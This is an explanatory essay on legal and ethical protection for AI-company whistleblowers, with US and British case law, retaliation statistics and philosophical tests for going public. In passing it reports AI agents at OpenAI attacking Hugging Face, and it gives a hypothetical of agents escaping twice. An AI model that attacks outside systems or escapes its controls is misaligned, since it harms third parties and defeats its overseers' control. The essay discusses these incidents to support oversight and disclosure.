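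He also said that he had sent the board a memo about weak security after a major incident, and that HR had formally warned him for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason for "a firing and not a warning" (thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his employer told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. That comes close to admitting that the memo was a contributing factor, and most whistleblowers lack such direct evidence. But SB 53 did not yet exist, and section 1102.5 would have protected the memo only if he reasonably believed it revealed a violation of law, and weak protection against foreign spies, though a serious problem, is not necessarily illegal.

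SB 53 might not fully protect an employee dismissed for reporting poor security, because the employee would have to connect the poor security to a catastrophic risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help more because it covers security lapses directly. Its list of internal recipients would probably also include a board that can address the problem.

### The executive who opposed a product

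In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep sexual material away from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation false.

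SB 53 would probably not apply, because the harms she described were not catastrophic risks as the act defines them. Federal labour law would almost certainly not protect her either, because she was an executive. Section 1102.5 could protect her if she had told managers that the product would break a law on protecting children, but not if she had only said it was a bad idea.

OpenAI gave a more specific reason for dismissing Beiermeister than it has given publicly for the October dismissals. A court could look at the colleague's complaint, the investigation and how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of similar conduct. If it had kept those managers, that would suggest the stated reason was a pretext, but if it had dismissed them, that would support its defence.

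### The xAI engineer's lawsuit

A former xAI engineer sued the company in a California state court in June 2026. He says it dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. No ruling or settlement has been reported.

His warnings about bias may have better protection than those about safety. Section 1102.5 could apply if he told managers that Grok discriminated by race in violation of civil rights law and he reasonably believed it. A general warning that Grok was unsafe would need another basis, such as a broken law or a danger that met SB 53's threshold. Because he reported inside the company, the court would not have to decide whether he chose a permitted outside recipient. Repeated complaints can also help prove that managers knew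 about them, although xAI might say that it dismissed him because of how he pursued them.

### What resigning changes: Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, which he told the Wall Street Journal had shocked him. He warned of human extinction as he resigned and later repeated the warning in testimony, which CBS News covered.

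Once Coxon resigned, Anthropic could no longer dismiss him, but he also gave up most of what a retaliation law could have protected. Someone who leaves voluntarily cannot usually claim reinstatement or lost pay, and normally loses any unvested shares. The California Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994) that a resignation counts as a dismissal only if the employer deliberately created or knowingly allowed conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave. Coxon said he left because of the danger of the technology, and that reason would not meet the standard.

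The former Anthropic employee still has to keep the company's secrets. He can say publicly that he fears advanced AI, but revealing an unreleased model's design could lead to a lawsuit. When he resigned, Anthropic had already promised not to enforce old non-disparagement terms against people who raised safety concerns. OpenAI had not made that promise when Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024.

Testifying gave Coxon a stronger legal position than repeating the same warning in an interview would have, because courts are reluctant to let a private contract keep evidence from a public body. If he has more evidence that Anthropic or another developer broke the law, federal trade secret immunity also allows him to give it confidentially to an official, and he does not have to be a current employee to use it.

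## How well do whistleblower laws protect people in practice?

Workers who file a retaliation complaint rarely win a ruling. About one in five Sarbanes-Oxley complaints to the US Labor Department ends in a settlement or a ruling for the worker, and nearly all of those are settlements. British claims also seem to settle far more often than they succeed at a hearing. Nobody has published comparable figures for AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from other industries.

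### How often do employers retaliate?

The best-known figures come from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed smaller companies and weak cases, which left 216 alleged frauds. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent, apparently not counting frauds that companies revealed themselves. Auditors exposed 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent.

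Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent (probably 14 of only 17) said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. About 29 per cent of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up in revenge for being fired.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 per cent of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent suffered harm to their careers. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Four of the 30 received death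 threats.

Ordinary workers report much less retaliation than famous whistleblowers do. In the 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, 22 per cent of US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they had experienced retaliation, according to the CFA Institute. Lists of famous whistleblowers leave out people who complained quietly and kept their jobs, so they probably overstate the risk of a routine report. An AI researcher who emails her manager about a skipped test is closer to the workers in the survey, but the famous cases are a better guide to her risk if she publicly accuses her company under her own name.

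### Why do so few workers win?

In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly studied all of the more than 700 Labor Department decisions on Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints from the law's first three years. OSHA ruled for the worker in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved, or 3.6 per cent. Workers won 6 of 93 appeals to the department's judges.

Most of the workers lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected two thirds of the cases on legal grounds, for instance because the law did not cover the employer or the subject of the report. The judges rejected 95 per cent of their cases on legal grounds. Many workers had missed the deadline, which was then 90 days. When the judges examined the company's reasons, which seems to have happened in only nine cases, workers won more than half the time.

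Congress has since doubled the filing deadline, and the Supreme Court extended the law to some contractors' employees in *Lawson v. FMR*. But the whistleblowers Moberly studied often lost because the law didn't cover their employer or their concern, and AI lab employees could still lose for either reason.

By June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and rejected 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). Employers' lawyers blamed the rejections on weak complaints. They may be partly right, since a worker can file without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. But a complaint can fail on legal grounds even if everything in it is true, so these figures don't show that most of the workers were wrong about what happened.

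Settlements distort win rates even more. A company that expects to lose has a good reason to pay the worker before anyone rules against it, which removes many of the strongest claims from the count. More recent OSHA figures list settlements separately. These are the outcomes of 803 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 9 | 1% |
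| Settlement | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The worker withdrew | 83 | 10% |
| The worker took the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |

Workers won 2 per cent of the time if only OSHA's own rulings count. If settlements count as well, 21 per cent of all complaints ended with something for the worker. An engineer with good documents cannot work out her own chances from either figure. The figures also leave out settlement amounts, and a settlement may be a small payment in return for silence.

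OSHA now has fewer people to investigate more whistleblower complaints. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose to 3,352, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. That is about 29 new cases per employee, up from 22. The agency's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of these staff to a new civil rights office, which would take over complaints under every statute except the workplace safety law. If Congress passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that office might handle AI complaints too.

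### British tribunals

Protect, a British charity that advises whistleblowers, gives a success rate of only 3 per cent for those who reach the tribunal stage (*Impact report 2024*, 2025). The barrister Joseph England disputes this use of the official statistics. In *Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing* (2023), he estimates that about two thirds of claims settle and about a quarter of those that reach trial succeed. His settlement estimate assumes that most workers who withdraw their claims have reached a private deal, which seems plausible but is hard to check.

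Both figures can be correct. Suppose workers bring 100 claims, of which 67 settle, 21 end some other way before a full hearing, and 12 go to a full hearing. If workers win three of those 12, they have won 3 per cent of all claims and 25 per cent of those that went to a full hearing.

None of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded at a full hearing in the second quarter of 2025–26 (Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising*), but the same caution applies to this statistic. It covers only one quarter and does not show how many of the cases had a full hearing. In Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success*, a lawyer at the firm says he thinks many of the claims are really workplace grievances. He also sees more claims drafted with AI tools.

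Even a good claim can take years. *Making whistleblowing work for society*, a University of Greenwich study of tribunal cases from 2015 to 2018, found that delays were growing and that many claimants had inadequate legal support. Some lost even though the tribunal accepted that they had made a disclosure in the public interest. The study also found that the authorities rarely investigated the wrongdoing itself, which might be the most disappointing result for someone who went to court to stop a dangerous model.

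### Do protection and rewards lead more people to report?

The evidence for rewards is better than the evidence for legal protection. Health care companies do a lot of business with the US government, so their employees are more likely to qualify for a share of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after they allowed for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. The three whistleblowers in their sample whose reward cases had settled received an average of $46.7 million.

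One study found no sign that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection had led more employees to come forward. Its data ended two years after Congress passed the law, which may be too early to judge the effect. If employees knew how rarely workers won cases under the law, they would also have had little reason to rely on it.

The SEC's award programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. We cannot tell from that total how many people would have reported without an award. Three quarters of award recipients had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisations, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by AIWI. Awards do not seem to have stopped them from going to their employers first.

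Rewards would be harder to use for AI safety, because the whistleblower's payment is a share of a penalty. If a dangerous model breaks no law, there is no penalty to share. Breaching California's SB 53 does carry a penalty, but it is capped at $1 million per violation. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, the whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year.

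Employers worry that protection and rewards encourage false reports. Dyck and colleagues tested this indirectly and found that weak shareholder lawsuits were less common in health care than elsewhere, but this is only weak evidence about false reports by employees. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the almost 25,000 tips the SEC received in the year to September 2024. An agency needs a way to handle people who file so many tips, though a large number of tips is not evidence of malice.

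A laboratory experiment by the economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) gives more support to the employers' worry. Protection that depended only on what the employee claimed to believe led to more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made participants who played prosecutors less willing to investigate. Stricter protection, which depended on the facts, reduced this problem. Volunteers risk far less than a researcher who could lose her career, so the experiment probably exaggerates how readily people make false reports. It still suggests that lawmakers should require some evidence for a reasonable belief, as most of the laws that could cover AI staff already do.

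### Do AI staff trust their reporting channels?

Interviews by AIWI, a whistleblower charity, suggest that many current and former staff at leading AI companies do not know, understand or trust their employer's internal channel. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. *Call on AI Companies*, which reports the interviews, does not say how many people AIWI spoke to or how it found them. People who talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common these views are.

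AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional second part takes another ten. Respondents do not have to name their employer. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by controlling how people reach the survey and by asking questions that only insiders should know how to answer. AIWI does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

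The survey will have the usual weakness of self-selected samples. Staff with a grievance may be more likely to answer, while the most frightened may stay away. AIWI's privacy terms might not reassure them, because AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

Staff have reason to be wary. Transformer points out that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their policies.

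Many insiders now go to journalists anonymously. AIWI identified 16 anonymous disclosures about AI between March 2025 and February 2026. One concerned OpenAI's security team, which had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages to work out which employees had access to the leaked information. If only five people knew about a failed test, anonymity may not protect the one who reported it.

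### Where AI insiders can get help

AIWI runs a directory of lawyers who advise whistleblowers for free. The Signals Network, one of its partners, urges insiders to seek legal advice as early as possible, even if they plan to stay anonymous. Early advice matters because an employee can lose her protection by sending a single message to the wrong recipient.

In Britain, Protect gives whistleblowers free legal advice. According to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026), it took on 3,589 new cases in 2025, up from 3,336 the year before. A DeepMind researcher can use the service but would not be a typical client, since more than half of Protect's callers in 2024 earned less than £30,000 a year.

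Paying for a lawsuit is harder than getting advice. Many American lawyers take whistleblower cases for a share of the proceeds, which can be worthwhile in a case of large fraud against the government. A researcher who warned of a danger that broke no law and quickly found another job may have little money to recover, and so little to offer a lawyer. Laws that make the employer pay the worker's legal fees help, but only if she wins.

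### What a reinstatement order may not repair

Trevor Murray's case against UBS shows how long a worker may wait. The bank dismissed him in 2012. A jury found for him in 2017, and the court awarded him about $900,000, plus almost $1.8 million in legal fees. An appeals court overturned the verdict, the Supreme Court revived his case in 2024, and the appeals court overturned the verdict again in 2025. An AI researcher reinstated after even three years, let alone 13, would find that the model she had warned about was obsolete.

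For many AI staff, lost shares would be a bigger problem than lost salary. In a hypothetical case, an engineer earns $280,000 a year and has $1.2 million in unvested shares, which will vest evenly over four years. Her company dismisses her for making a protected report. She wins her case two years later, having found no other work.

| Loss | Share price unchanged | Share price triples | Share price falls by two thirds |
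|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' salary | $560,000 | $560,000 | $560,000 |
| Shares due to vest during the case | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Shares due to vest afterwards | $600,000 | $1.8 million | $200,000 |
| Total if she does not return | $1.76 million | $4.16 million | $960,000 |

If the share price triples, back pay that excludes equity covers 13 per cent of her loss, and double back pay, as proposed in Grassley's bill, covers 27 per cent. If a reinstatement order restored her old grant, she would keep the shares due to vest afterwards, but she would still be missing $1.8 million of shares from the two years of the case. If the share price falls by two thirds, double back pay exceeds her total loss.

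If a dismissed engineer immediately finds a new job at the same salary, her back pay would be close to zero, because courts normally subtract what a worker earned elsewhere. The shares she lost would then be almost her whole loss. A sought-after engineer probably would find work that quickly, though her new employer might also give her shares. A law that protects AI staff should therefore require courts to restore lost equity or pay its value.

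Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to stay in the country. A researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave, but she must wait 180 days before taking a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to court. She could pursue the case from abroad, but if she won her job back, she would need a new visa to return to it. Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for people with information about criminal or terrorist organisations. Congress would probably have to change the rules to allow this.

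Courts can also do little about informal blacklisting. A court can order one company to take a worker back, but it cannot make other companies hire her, and she may never learn why they rejected her. Many of the employees in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study had to change industry, and often moved to another town to escape harassment. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed, according to AIWI.

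Some AI researchers may do better, because their skills are scarce and safety nonprofits may see a public warning as a reason to hire them. AIWI profiles six named whistleblowers, three of whom later founded organisations that work on AI accountability. But a researcher who wants to study the most advanced models has few possible employers, and a nonprofit job may not give her the same access to those models.

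## Should a catastrophic risk justify going public when no law has been broken?

A grave danger to the public can justify going to the press even if nobody has broken a law, but only when officials and outside experts are unlikely to act in time. An employee who does so should still withhold model weights and hazardous instructions. US law gives private-sector workers no clear right to make such a disclosure, so legislators would have to decide whether to create one and how narrow to make it.

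### The Right to Warn letter

The best-known proposal is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024. Eight of its 13 signatories had left the companies concerned, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

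1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of vested equity as punishment for it
2. a verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
3. a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets
4. no retaliation against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

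In the fourth principle, which goes furthest, the signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders explains what he and the other signatories intended. He separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as an internal discussion about safety. The third principle would let staff reveal such discussions but not trade secrets, while the fourth could cover both. In his example, an employee reports a concern anonymously, waits the 30 days that company policy allows for a reply, hears nothing, and then tells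 a reporter as little confidential information as she can. His example of misuse is someone who never tried the process and reveals intellectual property in a Twitter rant.

The letter does not define an "adequate" process, so a company could call its hotline adequate while an employee argues that no company hotline ever is. That vagueness is tolerable in a voluntary promise, but a law would need a third party to decide whether a process is adequate.

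### The case for an exception

Employees often have evidence that nobody else can get. An outsider can test a released model but cannot see a test result the company decided not to publish, or a model it uses only internally. Since the letter appeared, California and the EU have begun requiring developers to report some of this information, but companies still control much of what outsiders learn. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

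Legislators tend to act after a disaster, as Congress did with Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank. If only illegal conduct could justify disclosure, employees would have to keep quiet about dangers that legislators had not yet thought to regulate, which may be the ones the public most needs to hear about.

Courts mostly deal with harmful conduct afterwards, by making the company pay. No payment can compensate people who have died, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company owns. A company that delays a product because of a false alarm loses money, which a court can measure. This is a good reason to tolerate some false alarms, but it does not support a disclosure that could itself cause irreversible harm.

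The people at risk have also not agreed to the danger. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas argues that leaking state secrets may be justifiable if the leaker acts within suitable constraints and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. Because the public does not elect a private company's managers, her argument seems at least as strong when such a company accepts a risk of mass death on everyone else's behalf.

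A company could reply that its employees owe it loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists agree, while others see employment as just an exchange of labour for money. Even on that view, an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement has made a promise. But a company has a weaker moral claim to secrecy than a patient or client does. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a chapter in a professional ethics textbook, bases individual privacy on personal autonomy and finds no strong reason to protect organisations to the same degree.

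### Richard De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other employees who are worried about a product's safety. As quoted by Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, he thought they were morally permitted to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors
3. they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

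De George thought they were morally obliged to go public only if two further conditions were met:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

None of these conditions requires a broken law. The word "will" is the trouble for AI employees, because most of them fear something that might happen. De George's later wording, which appears in The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility*, extends the first condition to harm from a company's policies. That could include a decision to run agents with internet access inside the company. But it still requires that the company "will do" harm, and it gives no way to decide how likely the harm must be.

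Exhausting every internal channel can take months, and a dangerous training run may start within days. Using those channels is also harder for some employees than for others. Madeleine Kenyon argues in *Repercussions and responsibility* that theories like De George's assume a whistleblower who can safely complain to management, when people with seniority and credibility have much more leverage to do so. The assumption does not fit, for example, a junior researcher whose visa depends on her job.

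De George requires too little evidence. An employee needs documents to have a duty to go public, but not to be permitted to, so someone with only a hunch could go public once she had been to the board. A law that overrides confidentiality should require evidence from everyone it protects. AI employees could often meet this requirement by making a narrower claim. Test records could convince an impartial observer that agents escaped twice and that the company went ahead anyway, even if observers disagreed about how many people might die.

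Most AI warnings would fail the fifth condition, because the company may ignore the publicity and a rival may build the same thing. The law need not require employees to meet this condition, since nobody proposes to punish them for staying silent. But a disclosure that reveals secrets is hard to justify if it has no prospect of reducing the danger.

### Michael Davis and complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's account does not match what whistleblowers actually do. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, lists his three "paradoxes": whistleblowers often sacrifice more than morality normally demands (burden), some expose wrongs that injure nobody (missing harm), and many speak too late to prevent anything (failure). Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned his managers against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* and testified about it to a presidential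 commission after the explosion had killed seven people.

Davis proposes that employees must speak out to avoid complicity in wrongdoing. In Kenyon's paraphrase, the duty applies to a voluntary member of an organisation who learned of the problem through her involvement in it. She must also believe that the organisation is acting wrongly, that her involvement contributes to the problem, and that the problem will probably continue unless she reports it. These beliefs must be justified and true.

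Suppose an evaluator writes a safety case for a model and then finds that a test she relied on was invalid. Her managers still use the document to justify releasing the model, so her work contributes to the release. If exposing strangers to that risk is wrong, the company has already done wrong, even if no disaster happens. Davis's theory therefore works better for unlikely disasters than De George's does. But the company could still dispute that taking the risk is wrong, perhaps by arguing that the model will help find medicines that save more lives than the model endangers.

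Complicity is a poor basis for a legal right to disclose. A court cannot sensibly make an employee's job depend on whether a contested moral belief is true. A receptionist who finds a hidden test report has contributed nothing to the model, yet the public needs her information just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davis's account covers only current insiders, which would exclude most of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter. Kline mainly objects that the theory cannot explain why governments protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation, lower its share value and lead to job losses. The obvious explanation is that the public benefits, which is much closer to De George's view.

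### The case against an exception

A public warning can help thieves and competitors. An engineer who reveals that her company barely guards its newest model also shows thieves which company to target. If she reveals that a technique makes models more powerful but harder to monitor, she may alarm the public, but competitors also learn that the technique works. Employees can usually describe a danger without explaining the method behind it, and a law could require them to leave the method out. But a vague warning is easy for the company to deny and hard for a journalist to check. Going public is therefore least suitable for highly technical dangers, where the document that proves the danger may also contain the secret.

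Experts also disagree widely about the risk. Two researchers can read the same test results, and one may put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent while the other puts it at one in a million. If the law protects any sincere belief, an employee who loses an internal argument but still believes they are right can take it to a newspaper and be protected.

Courts have some experience with disputed dangers. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The government dismissed her. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court held that warnings about danger do not have to meet the stricter test for claims of gross mismanagement, which requires the agency's error to be beyond reasonable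 debate. She won her job back in 2011. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, therapists argued that they could seldom predict whether a patient would be violent. In 1976 the California Supreme Court still required them to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, even if that means breaking a confidence.

These cases show that a danger test can work despite uncertainty. But Chambers could cite accidents and staffing numbers, and the therapist in *Tarasoff* had heard a threat against a particular woman. A forecast about a model that nobody has built has no comparable support, so an exception should not cover confidential information that an employee leaks merely to support one.

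The objection about mistakes applies even if nearly every employee has good judgment. Suppose 200 people work on a harmless model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of badly overestimating its danger. If their errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one person makes this mistake. If each is free to go public alone, the most alarmed person decides for everyone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A false alarm could delay a useful medical product, wipe out much of a company's value or make the public less likely to believe the next warning.

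Requiring an independent evaluator to agree first would remove most of this problem. If the evaluator also errs 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a mistaken disclosure falls below 1 per cent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the employee and the evaluator may rely on the same faulty data. The requirement also doesn't help when there is no time for a check.

Finally, fear of leaks may stop people from speaking frankly at work. A researcher who thinks her message could end up in a newspaper may not write down that she puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, and her managers then miss the warning. OpenAI's research leaders defended the October dismissals on similar grounds, saying that they could not do their work without "a high degree of trust" (quoted by Financial Express). The dismissed researchers replied that terminations like theirs were "chilling the open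 culture" at the company.

Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger at an AI lab. An exception could reduce the fear of leaks by covering test results and company decisions but not colleagues' names or speculative messages. It would not remove that fear, because the decision to ignore a warning is sometimes recorded in one of those messages.

### How narrow could an exception be?

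These objections are better arguments for a narrow exception than for no exception. A workable exception might include the following limits, some of which resemble those in Britain's section 43H and Article 15 of the EU directive.

| Limit | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Size and probability of harm | A danger of many deaths or comparable harm; the larger the harm, the lower the probability needed |
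| Reasonable belief | Facts or test results that a reasonable specialist would take seriously |
| Prior report | A report to the board, a public authority or an approved evaluator, and a fixed time to respond |
| Urgency | No need to wait if the harm could happen, or become irreversible, before anyone responds |
| Necessary detail | Only the confidential information that people need to understand the danger |
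| Absolute exclusions | No model weights, hazardous instructions or security flaws that remain open to attack |

A fixed number of casualties, like SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, would be clearer than "many deaths". But employees would have to guess a figure that nobody can calculate, and an employee who foresaw 40 deaths would not be protected for going public. It would be better to let a court weigh both the size of the harm and its probability.

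The rule on prior reports should be stricter than the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, which lets an employee go straight to the public if her company has no adequate process. Even then, she can usually write to an attorney general or a member of Congress. She should be able to skip this step if she reasonably expects punishment or the destruction of evidence. The 30 days in Saunders's example would suit a product due for release in six months, but not a training run that starts next week.

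Urgency should only shorten the time an employee must wait before going public. It should not be required in every case, because then an employee whose warning about a slow danger had gone unanswered for a year could never go public, however strong her evidence.

The exclusions should have no exceptions. An employee who believes that a model can explain how to make a pathogen does not need to publish its answer, because she can show it to a biosecurity official and tell the press only that the model failed the test. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason not to release weights or instructions.

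### Would a confidential recipient be better?

Telling the public is the hardest form of whistleblowing to justify. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that it raises more ethical questions than reporting inside an organisation or to a supervisory authority. Reporting to a confidential recipient avoids many of these questions, because competitors and attackers learn nothing and a false alarm need not become public.

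A secure government office could store classified evidence, demand more documents from the company and perhaps stop a release. But it could lack technical staff, or the government could want the dangerous model for its own purposes. Even a competent authority may do too little. In the *Tarasoff* case, a therapist told the police about his patient's threat. They questioned the patient and released him, and he later killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

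Outside evaluators are more likely to understand the evidence. In *Speaking Truth to Power*, Jing describes the view of philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola that whistleblowing is a normal way for an organisation to correct itself, not an individual's heroic act. A protected right to speak to evaluators would fit that view well, since a researcher could send METR a worrying result as a routine part of her job. Jing objects that whistleblowing works this way only in organisations that are already fairly transparent. A lab that wants to hide a result may refuse to renew the evaluator's access.

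An evaluator cannot order a company to do anything, so it needs a way to warn the public. Saunders suggests that an independent organisation could announce, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. This would give the public a warning from a credible source while revealing almost nothing useful to attackers. He also wants reports to go to the board, a regulator and a technical body at the same time, so that no single recipient can suppress them.

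Legislators should therefore begin with these two confidential routes. A right to speak to approved evaluators seems more urgent, because US employees can already report some dangers to officials but have almost no protection when they talk to METR. Evaluators would need a legal duty to keep disclosures confidential, as well as funding that the labs do not control.

An exception for going public is still needed even if both routes exist. Officials and evaluators may behave better if they know an employee can go to the press when they ignore her. The public also has an interest in knowing what risks a company has decided to take, even if an official privately thinks they are acceptable.

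### A 2 per cent chance of thousands of deaths

Suppose an engineer believes there is a 2 per cent chance that her company's next model will help someone carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people. The company plans to release the model in two weeks, and no law forbids the release. Whether the law would protect her for going public depends on which legal test applies and, under one of the tests, on where her estimate comes from.

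| Test | Estimate based on failed safety tests | Estimate based on general forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Fails | Fails |
| Substantial and specific danger | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| Expected harm | 100 expected deaths | 100 expected deaths |

Under a "more likely than not" test, she loses because the attack has only a 2 per cent chance of happening. She would lose even if it threatened five million people. *Confidentiality and its limits* sets a stricter test for professionals who break a client's confidence, requiring a probability of major harm "approaching certainty". These are poor standards for catastrophes because, like a strict reading of "likely" in British law, they would exclude most warnings.

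To decide whether a danger was "substantial and specific", the court in *Chambers* looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Thousands of deaths are clearly substantial. The company would argue that a 2 per cent chance is too speculative to be specific. The engineer could answer that argument if the model's safeguards had failed in 40 of 200 tests and the release was two weeks away, because she could identify the weakness and explain how an attacker would use it. She would probably lose if she had reached the 2 per cent figure by averaging other people's forecasts about AI.

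An expected-harm test multiplies the 2% probability by the 5,000 possible deaths to get 100 expected deaths. That number is large, but it measures only the danger. To decide whether to go public, the employee also has to estimate how much the disclosure would reduce the danger and how much harm the disclosure would do.

Suppose a newspaper story would cut the risk by 10 per cent, saving ten lives on average, because it might lead the company to repair the safeguards. If the story also explained how to defeat the safeguards, it might raise the chance of the attack by 0.3 percentage points, causing 15 deaths on average. Publishing everything would then do more harm than good. Without the method, the story might be less convincing and save only eight lives, but it would cause no deaths. A confidential report to an agency that could delay the release might cut the risk by 30 per cent and save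 30 lives, so she should try that first. If the agency had already refused to act, the newspaper story without the method would be her best option. A full calculation would also include whatever people lose if the model is released late.

The calculation shows why the recipient and the amount of detail matter so much, but it would be a bad legal test. The engineer probably cannot tell a 2 per cent risk from a 0.2 per cent risk, yet the expected deaths are 100 at the higher risk and ten at the lower. An employee could also justify almost any leak by claiming a tiny chance of human extinction. The "substantial and specific danger" test avoids both problems by requiring concrete evidence. Legislators could improve it by stating that a low probability is enough when the possible harm is very large.

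### Does the same reasoning excuse a walkout?

Employees who stop work reveal no secrets, so the objections about rivals and attackers do not apply. A walkout also needs many people to join, so one person's mistake is less likely to cause it. In these respects a walkout is easier to justify than a leak, but it tells the public much less and may not reduce the danger.

De Maria (2008) argues in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* that whistleblowing and protest could reinforce each other, although people usually treat them as unconnected. For example, a walkout could draw attention to a report that officials had ignored. The law should still assess the two acts separately, because a good reason to tell an agency about a failed test doesn't necessarily justify stopping a company's work until it changes its plans.

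Davis's theory is more useful here than it is for disclosure. If an engineer reasonably believes that releasing a model would be seriously wrong, she can avoid contributing by refusing to carry out the release. She does not have to reveal a secret or show that her refusal will prevent the harm. Her refusal often will not prevent it, because a colleague can do the job, and for the same reason it usually does the company little damage.

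That supports a limited right to refuse a particular task without being dismissed. The engineer with the 2 per cent estimate should be able to refuse to release the model if her evidence comes from the failed tests, provided she explains why, hands over her work safely and accepts other work. British law already protects some refusals of this kind, but only when the danger is serious and imminent.

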